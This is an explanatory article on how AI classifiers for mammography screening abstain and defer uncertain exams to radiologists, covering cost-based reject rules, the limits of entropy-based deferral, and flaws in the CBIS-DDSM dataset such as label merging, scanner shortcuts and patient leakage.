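# Deferring uncertain mammograms to clinicians: how AI for breast screening abstains

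## Breast screening and what it means for a classifier to abstain

Breast screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are still small. European programmes typically invite women every two or three years from the age of 50. Radiologists look at every set of X-ray images, or mammograms, and find no cancer in about 99 cases out of 100. That workload has led several groups to build AI systems that decide the clear cases and leave the others to people. A system *abstains* when it gives no decision on a case, and *defers* when it also passes the case to a clinician.

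In breast screening, doubt alone is not quite the right basis for choosing which cases a classifier should hand over to a clinician. The reasons involve what happens to a woman after the X-ray, how often women who are screened turn out to have cancer, and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### From four images to a letter

Germany's programme is a convenient example because *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives counts at each step for 461,818 women. For each screening exam, a radiographer takes four images: one of each breast from above and one of each at an angle from the side. Two radiologists then read the exam independently, which is called double reading. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets a letter with a normal result. If at least one does, both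 discuss the images with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound, magnified X-ray views or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Some of these women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine.

Of every 1,000 women screened, about 118 had their exams sent to the conference, 42 were called back for tests, 10 had a biopsy recommended and 6.2 had cancer. Roughly 880 women got a normal letter because two readers agreed, and the conference cleared another 76. About 36 of the 42 recalled women did not have cancer. Radiologists had AI support for somewhat more than half of these exams. For the exams read without it, they recalled 38.4 women and found 6.0 cancers per 1,000 women.

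Recall and cancer detection rates differ between countries and between visits. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* (Duijm, van der Veer and colleagues, 2025) reports that women in the southern Netherlands were recalled after 5.2% of first exams but only 2.0% of later ones, when radiologists have older images to compare. Screening found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 first exams and 6.2 per 1,000 later ones. England's programme found 9.0 per 1,000 in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). It screens every three years, which gives tumours longer to grow between visits.

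Radiologists in North America, and many elsewhere, report their findings using the categories of the American College of Radiology (ACR) Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists the current categories, each with a chance of cancer and a next step.

| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not stated | More imaging, or comparison with older exams |
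| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 | Suspicious | Between 2% and 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer that a biopsy has already proven | Not stated | Treatment |

Category 4 covers a wide range of cancer risk, so radiologists split it into 4A (up to 10%), 4B (up to 50%) and 4C. At a screening visit, category 0 is in effect a recall, and the woman is assigned one of the other categories after further imaging. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) cite a screening cohort in which 7.5% of exams fell into category 0, well above the German and Dutch recall rates.

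### The cancers that a normal letter hides

Some women whose screening result is normal have cancer or will soon develop it. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening exam and before the next exam is due, usually because the woman has noticed a symptom. Duijm and colleagues found 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 first exams and 1.6 per 1,000 later exams. Interval cancers make up a larger share of cancers in England, where the gap between exams is longer. In *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues (2026) counted 463 screen-detected cancers and 260 interval cancers at one UK site. Half of the interval cancers were diagnosed more than 728 days after the exam.

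An interval cancer is not necessarily anyone's error, since the tumour may have been absent or invisible at screening. To check, radiologists review the old images knowing where the cancer was later found. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a Norwegian review, sorted cases into true negatives, two grades of "minimal sign", and false negatives with an obvious finding at the cancer site. The results depend a good deal on where reviewers draw the lines between these categories. In the UK series, 12.9% of the invasive interval cancers that reviewers could classify were visible in hindsight. The Dutch reviewers judged about 24% of theirs to have been missed, even though they did not count minimal signs as misses, because such findings have about a 0.5% chance of being cancer and Dutch readers do not recall women for them.

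Interval cancers also make up a minority of missed cancers. Among 901,133 Dutch exams, reviewers found 345 missed interval cancers and 992 cancers that readers should have caught at one screening visit but caught only at a later one. The women whose cancers were caught at a later screening had the better prognosis, with 93.8% alive after five years, compared with 86.9% of the women with missed interval cancers.

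Further tests therefore reveal a false recall soon after it happens. But a woman who is wrongly cleared gets the same letter as everyone else who is cleared, and nobody examines her again until she has symptoms or returns for screening two or three years later. Even then, screening staff learn of the error only if someone links the cancer registry to the old exam and has radiologists re-read it.

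This matters for any AI that *dismisses* exams, classing them as normal without any radiologist reading them. A year without apparent problems is weak evidence that such an AI misses few cancers. Professional advice has been correspondingly cautious. Writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) recommended that radiologists treat AI as an optional aid and remain free to overrule it.

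### Calcifications and masses

Much of the research on mammograms concerns two kinds of finding. One is calcifications, which are small calcium deposits that show as bright specks. Many are plainly harmless, such as the parallel tracks along blood vessels or large, dense lumps more than 2 or 3 mm across. The worrying ones are tiny, and they include "fine pleomorphic" calcifications, which vary in size and shape and usually measure less than half a millimetre, and "fine linear" ones, which form thin, irregular, sometimes branching lines. In *BI-RADS v2025*, Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026) report a much higher risk of cancer for these two patterns than for "amorphous" calcifications, which are too small or hazy for a radiologist to make out any shape. Specks stand out well against the surrounding tissue, but their outlines are hard to resolve, and any processing step that shrinks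 the image can erase the visible difference between a harmless speck and a dangerous one.

A mass is a lesion that takes up space, bulges outwards and is denser in the middle than at the edge. Radiologists judge it mainly by its shape, margin and density. A sharp border around at least three quarters of an oval mass is reassuring, while lines radiating from the edge are suspicious. Masses are large enough that fine resolution matters less, but they can be hard to see because a mammogram flattens the whole breast into one picture, and the glandular tissue lying over a mass can have the same density. BI-RADS calls a mass "obscured" when a quarter or more of its margin is hidden in this way. In the UK series, 69% of interval cancers were in dense breasts, compared with 38% of the cancers that screening found. Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues attribute the general link between density and interval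 cancers partly to this masking and partly to how fast the tumours grow.

A sharper image may resolve doubt about a calcification, but it helps much less with a mass behind dense tissue, because the information needed is not in the image at all.

### Coverage and selective risk

Computer scientists call the general technique selective classification, or classification with a reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system as a pair: a classifier *f*, which gives a label, and a selection function *g*, which equals 1 when the system decides and 0 when it abstains. Two numbers then sum up its performance:

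- coverage = E[*g*(x)], the share of cases that the system decides itself;
- selective risk = E[loss(*f*(x), y) · *g*(x)] / coverage, the average loss on those cases, where y is the true label.

If every error has a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among the cases the system decides. A system that decides 600 exams out of 1,000 and gets 3 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 0.5%, regardless of what clinicians do with the other 400.

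Most systems score their confidence in each answer and abstain when the score falls below a threshold. Varying the threshold traces out the risk-coverage curve. At one end, the system decides every case and has its ordinary error rate. As it abstains on more of the least certain cases, the error rate on the rest should fall, and how steeply depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

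*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to choose a point on the curve with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The user sets a target error rate. The procedure sorts a set of labelled cases by confidence, tries a threshold, counts the errors among the cases above it, and uses the binomial distribution to compute the highest true error rate compatible with that count. If this bound is below the target, the procedure tries a looser threshold; if not, it tries a stricter one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it labelled every image. With a target of 1%, it labelled 78% of the images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

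Screening needs error rates far below 1%, and lower rates take more cases to prove. By the same binomial formula, showing with 99.9% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 6,900 decided cases with no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that a system that must never err has to abstain on every case under some distributions of cases, even if it is a simple linear classifier.

A plain error rate also doesn't show how many cancers a program misses, which matters most in screening. A program that called every German exam normal would find no cancers, yet its error rate at full coverage would be 0.6%, below a 1% target. Missed cancers and false alarms therefore need to be weighted separately.

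### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out how to weigh errors against abstentions in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The idea is to compare the expected cost of each possible action and take the cheapest. For screening, let *p* be the probability of cancer given the images, and measure all costs in human reads, counting the two radiologists and their conference together as one read. Suppose a missed cancer costs as much as 1,000 reads and a false recall as much as 10. Suppose also, for now, that human readers are never wrong. Then:

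- dismissing the exam costs 1,000 × *p* on average, because it is a mistake only if there is cancer;
- recalling the woman costs 10 × (1 − *p*), because it is a mistake only if there is none;
- deferring to the readers costs 1, whatever *p* is.

Dismissal is better than deferral when 1,000*p* is less than 1, which means *p* is below 0.1%. Immediate recall is better than deferral when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 90%. Everything in between goes to the radiologists. In general, the lower threshold is the cost of a read divided by the cost of a miss, and the upper one is 1 minus the cost of a read divided by the cost of a false recall. These two errors have very different costs in screening, but textbook versions often give them the same cost, which places the thresholds symmetrically at *c* and 1 − *c*, as in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*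 (2020).

An exam of average risk, 0.62% in the German figures, falls well inside the band for deferral, since dismissing it would carry a loss equivalent to 6.2 reads. With losses set this way, an AI can save work only if it assigns a large share of exams a risk far below average. An AI that gave every woman the same 0.62% would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies, but it would defer every exam and so have a coverage of zero.

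The costs assigned to errors and abstentions are open to dispute. Geifman and El-Yaniv remark that in many applications nobody can set them meaningfully, and breast screening is surely one of those applications. A Canadian analysis cited by Shafie and colleagues puts treatment at about CAD 14,500 for the earliest stage and more than CAD 500,000 for some of the most advanced cases. But a missed cancer may not reach an advanced stage, and treatment costs don't account for the possible loss of the woman's life.

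A programme can avoid setting a penalty for abstaining by fixing either the selective risk it will tolerate or the share of exams its radiologists have time to read. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by the expected loss of the best available decision and abstains above a cut-off. A programme that sets a tolerated risk must still decide how many false recalls are as bad as one missed cancer, because the loss depends on that ratio.

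Chow's rule also depends on *p* being correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. In screening, *p* needs to be accurate close to the thresholds. Radiologists read an exam whether its true risk is 20% or 40%, but confusing 0.05% with 0.2% changes the decision.

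### When the readers make mistakes too

Real readers miss cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme for 2011 to 2016, when screening detected only 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers despite double reading. Let *s* be the readers' sensitivity, the share of cancers they flag, and *q* the share of healthy women they recall. Deferring an exam now costs

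1 + 1,000 × *p*(1 − *s*) + 10 × (1 − *p*)*q*

because the programme pays for the read and, on top of it, for the readers' own misses and false recalls. Comparing this with the other two actions gives new thresholds:

- dismiss if *p* < (1 + 10*q*) / (1,000*s* + 10*q*);
- recall if *p* > (10(1 − *q*) − 1) / (10(1 − *q*) + 1,000(1 − *s*)).

The German counts put *q* at about 3.6%. With that value and several levels of sensitivity, the thresholds move as follows.

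| Readers | Dismiss below | Recall above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.10% | 90% |
| Sensitivity 99% | 0.14% | 44% |
| Sensitivity 95% | 0.14% | 14% |
| Sensitivity 70% | 0.19% | 2.8% |

The lower threshold only about doubles, while the upper one falls sharply. For an exam with an even chance of cancer, recalling the woman at once has an expected loss equivalent to 5 reads. Sending her exam to readers who miss one cancer in twenty has an expected loss of about 26 reads, nearly all of it from the chance that they miss a cancer. Letting a reader overrule a strong suspicion of cancer therefore adds a large expected loss, even if readers rarely miss cancers.

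The bottom row is exaggerated because the 70% figure counts cancers that were invisible on the images or arose later, whereas an exam that an AI scores as highly suspicious usually has something visible on it. The right *s* is the readers' sensitivity for similar exams, which will differ between a spiculated mass in a fatty breast and a faint one behind dense tissue. When *s* and *q* vary from case to case, the probability of cancer alone is not enough to decide what to do. If readers would always miss a certain kind of cancer, deferring those exams has no benefit, however unsure the AI is.

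### Uncertain is not the same as suspicious

Many systems compute an uncertainty score and defer when it is high, without using costs. The score estimates how likely the model's output is to be wrong. A common choice is entropy, which for two outcomes is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It peaks at 1 bit when *p* is 50% and drops to zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%.

A rule based on entropy will normally treat an exam with a calibrated 2% chance of cancer as a confident "normal", because its entropy is only 0.14 bits. "No cancer" would be correct for 98 in 100 such exams, but dismissing 1,000 of them would send normal letters to 20 women with cancer, on average. A 2% risk is about three times the average in the German programme and twenty times the dismissal threshold under the assumptions above. It is also the boundary between BI-RADS categories 3 and 4, where radiologists who have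 finished their work-up choose between watching a finding and taking a biopsy.

Changing the cut-off does not fix this, because entropy is the same for a 2% probability of cancer as for a 98% probability. A cut-off of 0.47 bits lets the AI recall women at 90%, but it also lets the AI dismiss everyone below 10%. Restricting dismissals to women below 0.1% requires a cut-off of 0.011 bits, which prevents the AI from recalling anyone below 99.9%.

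Franc and colleagues' result suggests that expected loss is the better score. If a miss counts as 1,000 reads and a false recall as 10, the AI's best choice on its own is to recall the woman, whether her risk is 2% or 50%. The expected loss is 9.8 reads for the 2% exam and 5 for the 50% exam, so by this measure the 2% exam needs a human more. The loss peaks at a risk of almost exactly 1%, where entropy is very low and an entropy rule would give the exam low priority for deferral.

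### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

A model can also be unsure for two unrelated reasons. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separate ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines a case as ambiguous if the label itself is unclear for similar cases, and as novel if the training data included few or no similar cases. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

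An amorphous cluster of calcifications is ambiguous. Some of these clusters are cancer and some are not, but they look alike on the images, so even a million more training examples would only give a better estimate of the proportion that are cancer. A breast with an implant is unfamiliar to a model trained on few images of implants, and more examples would help a great deal. The same is true of images from a new make of X-ray machine.

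The difference between ambiguity and novelty matters in practice because a network's output probability can reveal ambiguity without giving any sign of novelty. A network may well return a probability close to 0 or 1 even for an image unlike everything in its training set. Detecting novelty takes another signal, such as disagreement between several versions of the model. El-Yaniv and Wiener study a case in which all abstentions come from having seen too little data. They assume that labels have no noise, so nothing is ambiguous, and their system decides only when every classifier that fits the training data agrees on the answer. Novelty also undermines the guarantees. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound holds for new cases drawn from the same population as the labelled ones, and cases from a hospital with a different scanner may not meet that condition.

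### Three designs

Mammography systems defer cases in one of three ways. Some defer when the model is uncertain, whichever class it predicts. If the probabilities are calibrated, this is Chow's rule for the special case in which a miss and a false alarm are considered equally bad. It suits experiments on collections of known lesions better than screening.

Other systems defer whenever the risk is not low. The AI dismisses exams whose estimated chance of cancer is below a threshold, and radiologists read the rest, even when the model is confident about them. Setting that threshold is difficult mainly because cancers are so rare. One variant, which Eisemann and colleagues call decision referral, adds an upper threshold. The AI classifies exams below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper one as highly suspicious, and refers those in between to radiologists. Risk triage, a more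 cautious approach, ranks exams by their estimated chance of cancer and uses the ranking to decide how many radiologists read each one.

The remaining design uses past cases to estimate, for each range of AI scores, whether the clinician or the AI has been right more often, rather than assuming the clinician is always right. It needs records of the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome for the same women, and in screening the true outcome may not be known for years.

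## CBIS-DDSM: a public collection of calcifications and masses, and how its images are prepared

Experiments on deferral need mammograms with a known diagnosis, and hospitals publish few of them. Many researchers therefore use CBIS-DDSM, the Curated Breast Imaging Subset of the Digital Database for Screening Mammography, which is free to download and includes an outline and a diagnosis for each lesion. But its images are scans of X-ray film from an archive built in the 1990s, and they differ from the mammograms read in a screening programme in ways that affect any result on abstention.

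### From film archive to lesion collection

The parent archive, DDSM, holds 2,620 screening exams from four American medical centres. *Multi-task fusion for improving mammography screening data classification* (Wimmer, Sluiter and colleagues, 2021) lists 695 normal exams, 870 benign, 141 "benign without callback" and 914 with cancer. More than a third of the exams contain cancer, compared with 0.6% in the German programme.

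Lee, Gimenez and colleagues (2017) turned part of this archive into CBIS-DDSM, as they describe in *A curated mammography data set for use in computer-aided detection and diagnosis*. They converted the obsolete image files to DICOM, the standard format for medical images, kept only images that show a lesion, and defined fixed training and test sets so that research groups could compare results. The collection has 3,568 lesion outlines (1,696 of masses and 1,872 of calcifications) in 3,032 images. A lesion that shows in both views of a breast is counted twice. Counting each lesion once gives 970 masses and 1,045 calcification findings.

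A mammographer also reviewed the doubtful mass annotations, and the team removed the images in which no mass was clearly visible. The paper reports 339 such images, while The Cancer Imaging Archive, which hosts the collection, reports 254. Some of those annotations were probably mistakes, but others may have marked masses hidden by dense tissue, which a deferring system ought to refer to a clinician. The remaining masses are therefore probably easier than the ones radiologists face.

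The team then redrew the mass outlines with a segmentation algorithm. On 118 images that a radiologist had outlined by hand, the average overlap with the radiologist's drawing rose from 0.40 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. They left the calcification outlines unchanged.

### What "benign" covers

Pathology confirmed the labels for cancers, though papers often describe all the labels this way. For benign cases, the archive also accepted ultrasound or "some other means", according to the University of South Florida's *DDSM数据库*, a Chinese repost of the archive's old home page. The label "benign without callback" has even weaker support, because it records a judgement made at screening, when a radiologist saw something worth marking but ordered no further films or biopsy.

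Most users merge the "benign without callback" group into "benign". Wimmer and colleagues did so, and *MedFormer-UR* (Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed, 2026) calls it common practice. In *CBIS-DDSM-R*, a reprocessed version of the collection, Sánchez-Femat, Galván-Tejada and colleagues (2025) report that 21.3% of records are benign without callback, 35.0% are benign and 43.7% are malignant. After merging, nearly four in ten "benign" findings are ones that a radiologist judged benign without calling the patient back.

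Suppose a classifier correctly clears 95% of those easy findings but only 65% of the benign findings that needed tests. On the merged class it clears 76%, well above its rate on the cases where a radiologist wanted help. Merging also makes the risk-coverage curve look better. A model tends to be confident about the easy findings, so it decides them first and gets them right, which lowers the selective risk.

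There is still a case for merging the two benign groups, since a screening AI will encounter many harmless findings and must not flag them. Reporting the groups separately would address both concerns.

### No normal exams, no full exams, no digital images

CBIS-DDSM has no images of breasts without a lesion, so it cannot be used to measure how many healthy women an AI would clear. Of its 1,644 cases, 758 (46%) are malignant, so probabilities well calibrated on it will be far too high for screening.

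CBIS-DDSM also lacks complete exams. A radiologist compares the left breast with the right, but the collection includes only the views with a lesion. Wimmer and colleagues worked around this by matching its images to the original archive. They excluded 329 exams whose status was unclear and a few that were incomplete or inconsistent, which left 2,254 exams with all four views.

Borrowing normal exams from DDSM brings a different problem, because many of them were digitized on a scanner that was rarely used for abnormal exams. In the archive's volume table, which lists the make of film scanner for each batch, a DBA Systems scanner accounts for 430 of the 695 normal exams, 97 of the 914 cancers and none of the benign cases. As a result, 82% of the exams from that scanner are normal, compared with 13% of the others. A network that picks up traces of the scanner in an image can use them to guess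 that the exam is normal. *Impact of multi-source data augmentation on performance of convolutional neural networks* (2023) took its negative mammograms from DDSM and its abnormal ones from CBIS-DDSM.

Leaving out the normal exams reverses the shortcut, because every remaining DBA exam in the archive is a cancer case. The imbalance seems to be an accident of the project's history. Bowyer (1998), in *Digital Image Database with Gold Standard and Performance Metrics*, reported that the DBA machine was the first one at Massachusetts General Hospital, never worked as described, and by then was unplugged, with a replacement doing the scanning.

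Newer collections fix some of these faults but have others. *VinDr-Mammo*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), has 5,000 complete digital exams from two hospitals in Hanoi, and 67% of the breasts are in BI-RADS category 1. Its labels, however, are radiologists' assessments, because the team had no biopsy results.

### Preparing a mammogram

Raw mammograms vary in brightness, orientation and size for reasons unrelated to cancer, and researchers try to remove that variation before giving the images to a network. Shafie and colleagues document their procedure for two digital collections, one from the screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador (NLBS) and one from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition.

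1. Read the pixel values. A DICOM file can include tables for converting its stored numbers. The modality table turns a machine's raw numbers into standard values, and the value-of-interest table, which some files lack, sets the range that a screen should display.
2. Invert reversed images. In files marked MONOCHROME1, low numbers mean bright, so the program flips the scale to make tissue brighter than the background.
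3. Mirror every right breast, so that all breasts face the same way.
4. Mask and crop. The program takes the typical brightness along the image border as background, treats anything above a low threshold as breast, fills the holes and smooths the edge. It then crops to the breast with a 10% margin and sets everything outside the mask to zero.
5. Resize the result to 1,520 × 912 pixels.
6. Normalise, so that the darkest pixel in each image becomes 0 and the brightest becomes 1.
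7. Augment, in training only. Each time the network sees an image, the program rotates it by up to 10 degrees, scales it by up to 10%, shifts it by up to 5% and slightly alters its brightness and contrast. This discourages the network from memorising exact pixels.
8. Copy the grey image into three channels, because the network expects colour, and standardise the values with the mean and spread that its pre-training used.

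Any of these steps can go wrong without an error message. If the program misses an inverted file, calcifications appear as dark specks. If it normalises each image by its own minimum and maximum pixel values, one very bright object, such as a metal clip, squeezes the tissue into a narrower range of greys. Test images have to go through the same steps as training images, apart from augmentation, or they will differ in kind from the images used to train the model.

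Film needs a different first step because the same grey level can stand for different densities on different scanners. Lee and colleagues therefore converted each scan to optical density, a measure of how strongly the film blocks light. They then clipped the values to between 0.05 and 3.0 to reduce noise and stored the result as 16-bit greyscale. This makes the grey levels comparable across scanners but doesn't correct differences in sharpness or image size.

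Scanned films also contain clutter, which Bowyer describes as lettering from the film cassette, stuck-on labels, pen marks and the tape that staff put over patients' names before scanning. Using a brightness threshold to find breast tissue can pick up a bright label as well, so the program behind CBIS-DDSM-R keeps only the largest connected bright region. In side views, it also blacks out a triangle in the brighter upper corner, where the chest muscle shows. Sánchez-Femat and colleagues checked 150 side views and found that this had worked in 144.

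Their program starts with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 × 3 block around it. This is harmless when the filtered copy is used only to locate the breast, but it would be risky as input to a classifier because the filter removes tiny specks. At 50 micrometres per pixel, a speck 0.1 mm wide covers a 2 × 2 square. It fills at most four of the nine pixels in any block, so the middle value is always background.

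### How much a small calcification loses

The archive's scanners had resolutions of 42, 43.5 or 50 micrometres per pixel. At 50 micrometres, a calcification 0.3 mm across spans six pixels, enough to show roughly whether it is round or jagged. Bowyer's sample film is 4,608 pixels high and 2,928 wide, but many standard networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking the film to that size leaves a six-pixel calcification less than half a pixel wide and less than a third of a pixel high.

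The table shows the same calculation for several input sizes used in mammography studies, with a 10 mm mass for comparison. The figures are for a program that shrinks the whole film without cropping it first.

| Input, rows × columns | 0.3 mm calcification, width × height in pixels | 10 mm mass, width × height in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 4,608 × 2,928 (full film) | 6 × 6 | 200 × 200 |
| 1,520 × 912 | 1.9 × 2.0 | 62 × 66 |
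| 1,152 × 892 | 1.8 × 1.5 | 61 × 50 |
| 576 × 448 | 0.9 × 0.8 | 31 × 25 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.5 × 0.3 | 15 × 10 |

The resizing method determines how much of the speck remains at 224 × 224. If each new pixel is the average of the old pixels it replaces, a speck that falls inside one new pixel keeps about 13% of its contrast. Plain linear interpolation uses only the few old pixels nearest each sampling point, and at this scale it would miss about four in five such specks entirely. Petrini and Kim (2025), in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Detection in Mammograms*, used averaging to halve their 1,152 × 892 images and also tried a network that learns how to resize.

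The mass is still visible as a blob, but resizing a tall film to a square shrinks its height more than its width, so a round mass becomes 1.5 times as wide as it is high. Cropping to the breast and keeping the proportions both help, but even at 1,520 × 912 pixels, a 0.3 mm speck is only about two pixels across. A network could detect the speck, and perhaps how the specks in a cluster are arranged, but could hardly tell whether a speck's outline is smooth or irregular.

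Experiments on masses are consistent with this. Buyukdemirci and Saritas (2026), in *Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection*, trained 18 detectors on VinDr-Mammo at six image sizes, from 512 × 416 to 1,600 × 1,280, and kept the rest of each detector's setup nearly constant. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and here counts a mass as found if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. For the smallest third of masses, the median score rose from 0.367 at the lowest resolution to 0.441 at the highest. It rose by only 0.007 for medium masses and 0.032 for large ones. These medians exclude 51 of the 108 combinations of detector and image size because they scored below 0.60 overall, so the results describe only the better-performing combinations.

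The study did not cover calcifications. But higher resolution helped even with its "small" masses, which could still be about 24 pixels across at the lowest resolution. It would presumably help much more with a calcification that has shrunk to less than a pixel.

Image preparation affects what an uncertainty score means. If resizing erases a calcification, training cannot recover it, and the model may be confidently wrong because the resized image looks clean. A radiologist could still see the calcification in the full-resolution original, which makes this a good case to defer, but the uncertainty score cannot reflect detail that is missing from the model's input.

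### Crops, patches and whole images

One way to avoid the loss of detail is to crop the image before giving it to the network. Xi, Shu and Goubran (2018), in *Abnormality Detection in Mammography using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that a typical lesion fills about 200 × 200 pixels of a 3,000 × 4,600 image. They trained on crops of the lesions, which fit a 224 × 224 input with hardly any shrinking. Their best network reached 92.5% accuracy at telling calcifications from masses, a far easier task than telling benign lesions from malignant ones.

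CBIS-DDSM supplies ready-made crops centred on each lesion. These keep fine detail when the lesion is small, but fitting them to a network's fixed input size enlarges small crops and shrinks large ones, which removes information about the lesion's actual size. A single coarse calcification 3 mm wide can then fill as much of the frame as a much smaller one, although size helps radiologists recognise harmless calcifications. More importantly, the lesion in each crop has already been found. Abstaining on a crop therefore reflects uncertainty about whether a known finding is malignant, which is closer to the decision about a biopsy than to screening.

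In *End-to-end Training for Whole Image Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Shen (2017) cut ten overlapping patches from each lesion and ten from the background of the same mammogram. Shen trained a network to sort the patches into five classes: background, benign calcification, malignant calcification, benign mass and malignant mass. Shen then extended the training to whole images. The network learns from the patches what lesions look like in close-up, and can then search a whole mammogram without the lesions' locations being marked. However, the background patches all come from mammograms that contain a lesion.

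A model's input resembles screening only if the model sees whole images, all four from each exam, and most of the exams are normal. CBIS-DDSM can supply whole images, but not complete four-image exams or a mostly normal set of exams.

### The same woman in training and test

Most women in the collection have at least two images, often two views of the same lesion. If researchers randomly assign 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing, any partner view of a test image has an 80% chance of being in the training set. The network can then score well by recognising the breast or the lesion instead of the signs of cancer. This problem, called leakage, would probably distort abstention too. A model that recognises a case will be confident and right, so its uncertainty score will seem to separate right answers from wrong ones better than it would for new patients.

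The remedy is to keep all of a woman's images on one side of the split, but this is easy to get wrong with CBIS-DDSM. The Cancer Imaging Archive warns that the patient field in the image files contains a different identifier for each view and each crop. As a result, the dataset's 1,566 women appear as 6,671 patients, and the US government's Imaging Data Commons lists 6,671 subjects. A researcher who groups images by that field will believe that the split is by patient, when almost none of a woman's images are grouped together. The real patient number is in the middle of the identifier.

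The official split can also put the same patient in both training and test data, because Lee and colleagues divided masses and calcifications separately and some women have both. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, found no overlap within either set, but when they combined the two, 31 patients appeared in both training and test data. That is about 2% of the women, enough to affect a close comparison between models but not to explain a large gain.

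Random splitting by image can do far more damage. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, a 2026 paper on eye images, cites an experiment with brain scans in which such splitting inflated test accuracy by 29% to 55%. The effect is probably smaller in mammography, because two views of a breast differ more than neighbouring slices of a brain, which are nearly identical.

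Splitting by patient does not remove shortcuts that whole batches of patients share. Toufah and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier trained only on image dimensions could predict malignancy in CBIS-DDSM. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averaged 0.654 over 20 splits by patient, with 0.688 for calcifications and 0.635 for masses. On the official splits it was below 0.60 for both types, though the team's copy lacked most of the calcification test images. The archive's uneven use of scanners is a likely reason that image dimensions predict malignancy.

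Resizing every image to the same dimensions hides this clue but may leave others. Toufah and colleagues resized all the images in a Saudi collection to 224 × 224 and could still predict the BI-RADS class from four simple texture measurements, with an AUC of 0.847.

### How AI does on each type of lesion

Published results often pool calcifications and masses, and recent figures for each type are scarce. One source is *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (Mathur, McNally and colleagues, 2025). The study, from Mount Sinai in New York, included women whose screening exam had led to a stereotactic biopsy, in which X-ray images guide the needle. The exams used tomosynthesis, which builds a stack of slices from several low-dose X-rays. A commercial program, Transpara 1.7.1, had scored each lesion from 1 to 100.

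Of the 212 lesions, 162 (76%) were calcifications and only 10 were masses. The rest were distortions of the tissue or differences between the breasts. The AUC was 0.70 for calcifications (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.82) and 0.84 for masses (0.57 to 1). Ten masses are too few to show that the program performs better on masses.

The sample is also far from typical. Radiologists had already judged every lesion suspicious, so the sample excluded easy negatives. Mount Sinai prefers to guide biopsies by ultrasound, which shows most masses but few calcifications, so the masses in the study were mainly those that ultrasound could not find. The program's specificity, the share of benign lesions it scored as low risk, was 24%. Mathur and colleagues cite a study of 4,824 ordinary screening exams in which the same version of the program had a specificity of 68.5%.

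The lesions most relevant to deferral are the 44 that the program scored as low risk, not counting a lymphoma that the analysis excluded. Two of the 44 (4.5%) were breast cancers. Mathur and colleagues suggest that a low score could let radiologists class some clusters of small, round calcifications as "probably benign", a category for findings with at most a 2% chance of cancer, and avoid a biopsy. But with so few lesions, the confidence interval for the true cancer rate runs from 0.8% to about 17%, and the study gives no separate rate for round calcifications.

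## Two models that report their uncertainty on CBIS-DDSM

Two groups have used CBIS-DDSM to train networks that give an uncertainty score with each diagnosis. Sibhai and colleagues built MedFormer-UR, which classifies masses and calcifications as benign or malignant. Chegini and Mahloojifar (2025), in *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information*, worked only on masses and converted their model's uncertainty into BI-RADS categories. Both groups present uncertainty scores as making diagnosis more reliable. The MedFormer-UR results show that errors are more common among uncertain cases, but not that the new design identifies those cases better than the old one did. The mass model's most striking result is based on three cancers.

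### Softmax confidence and temperature

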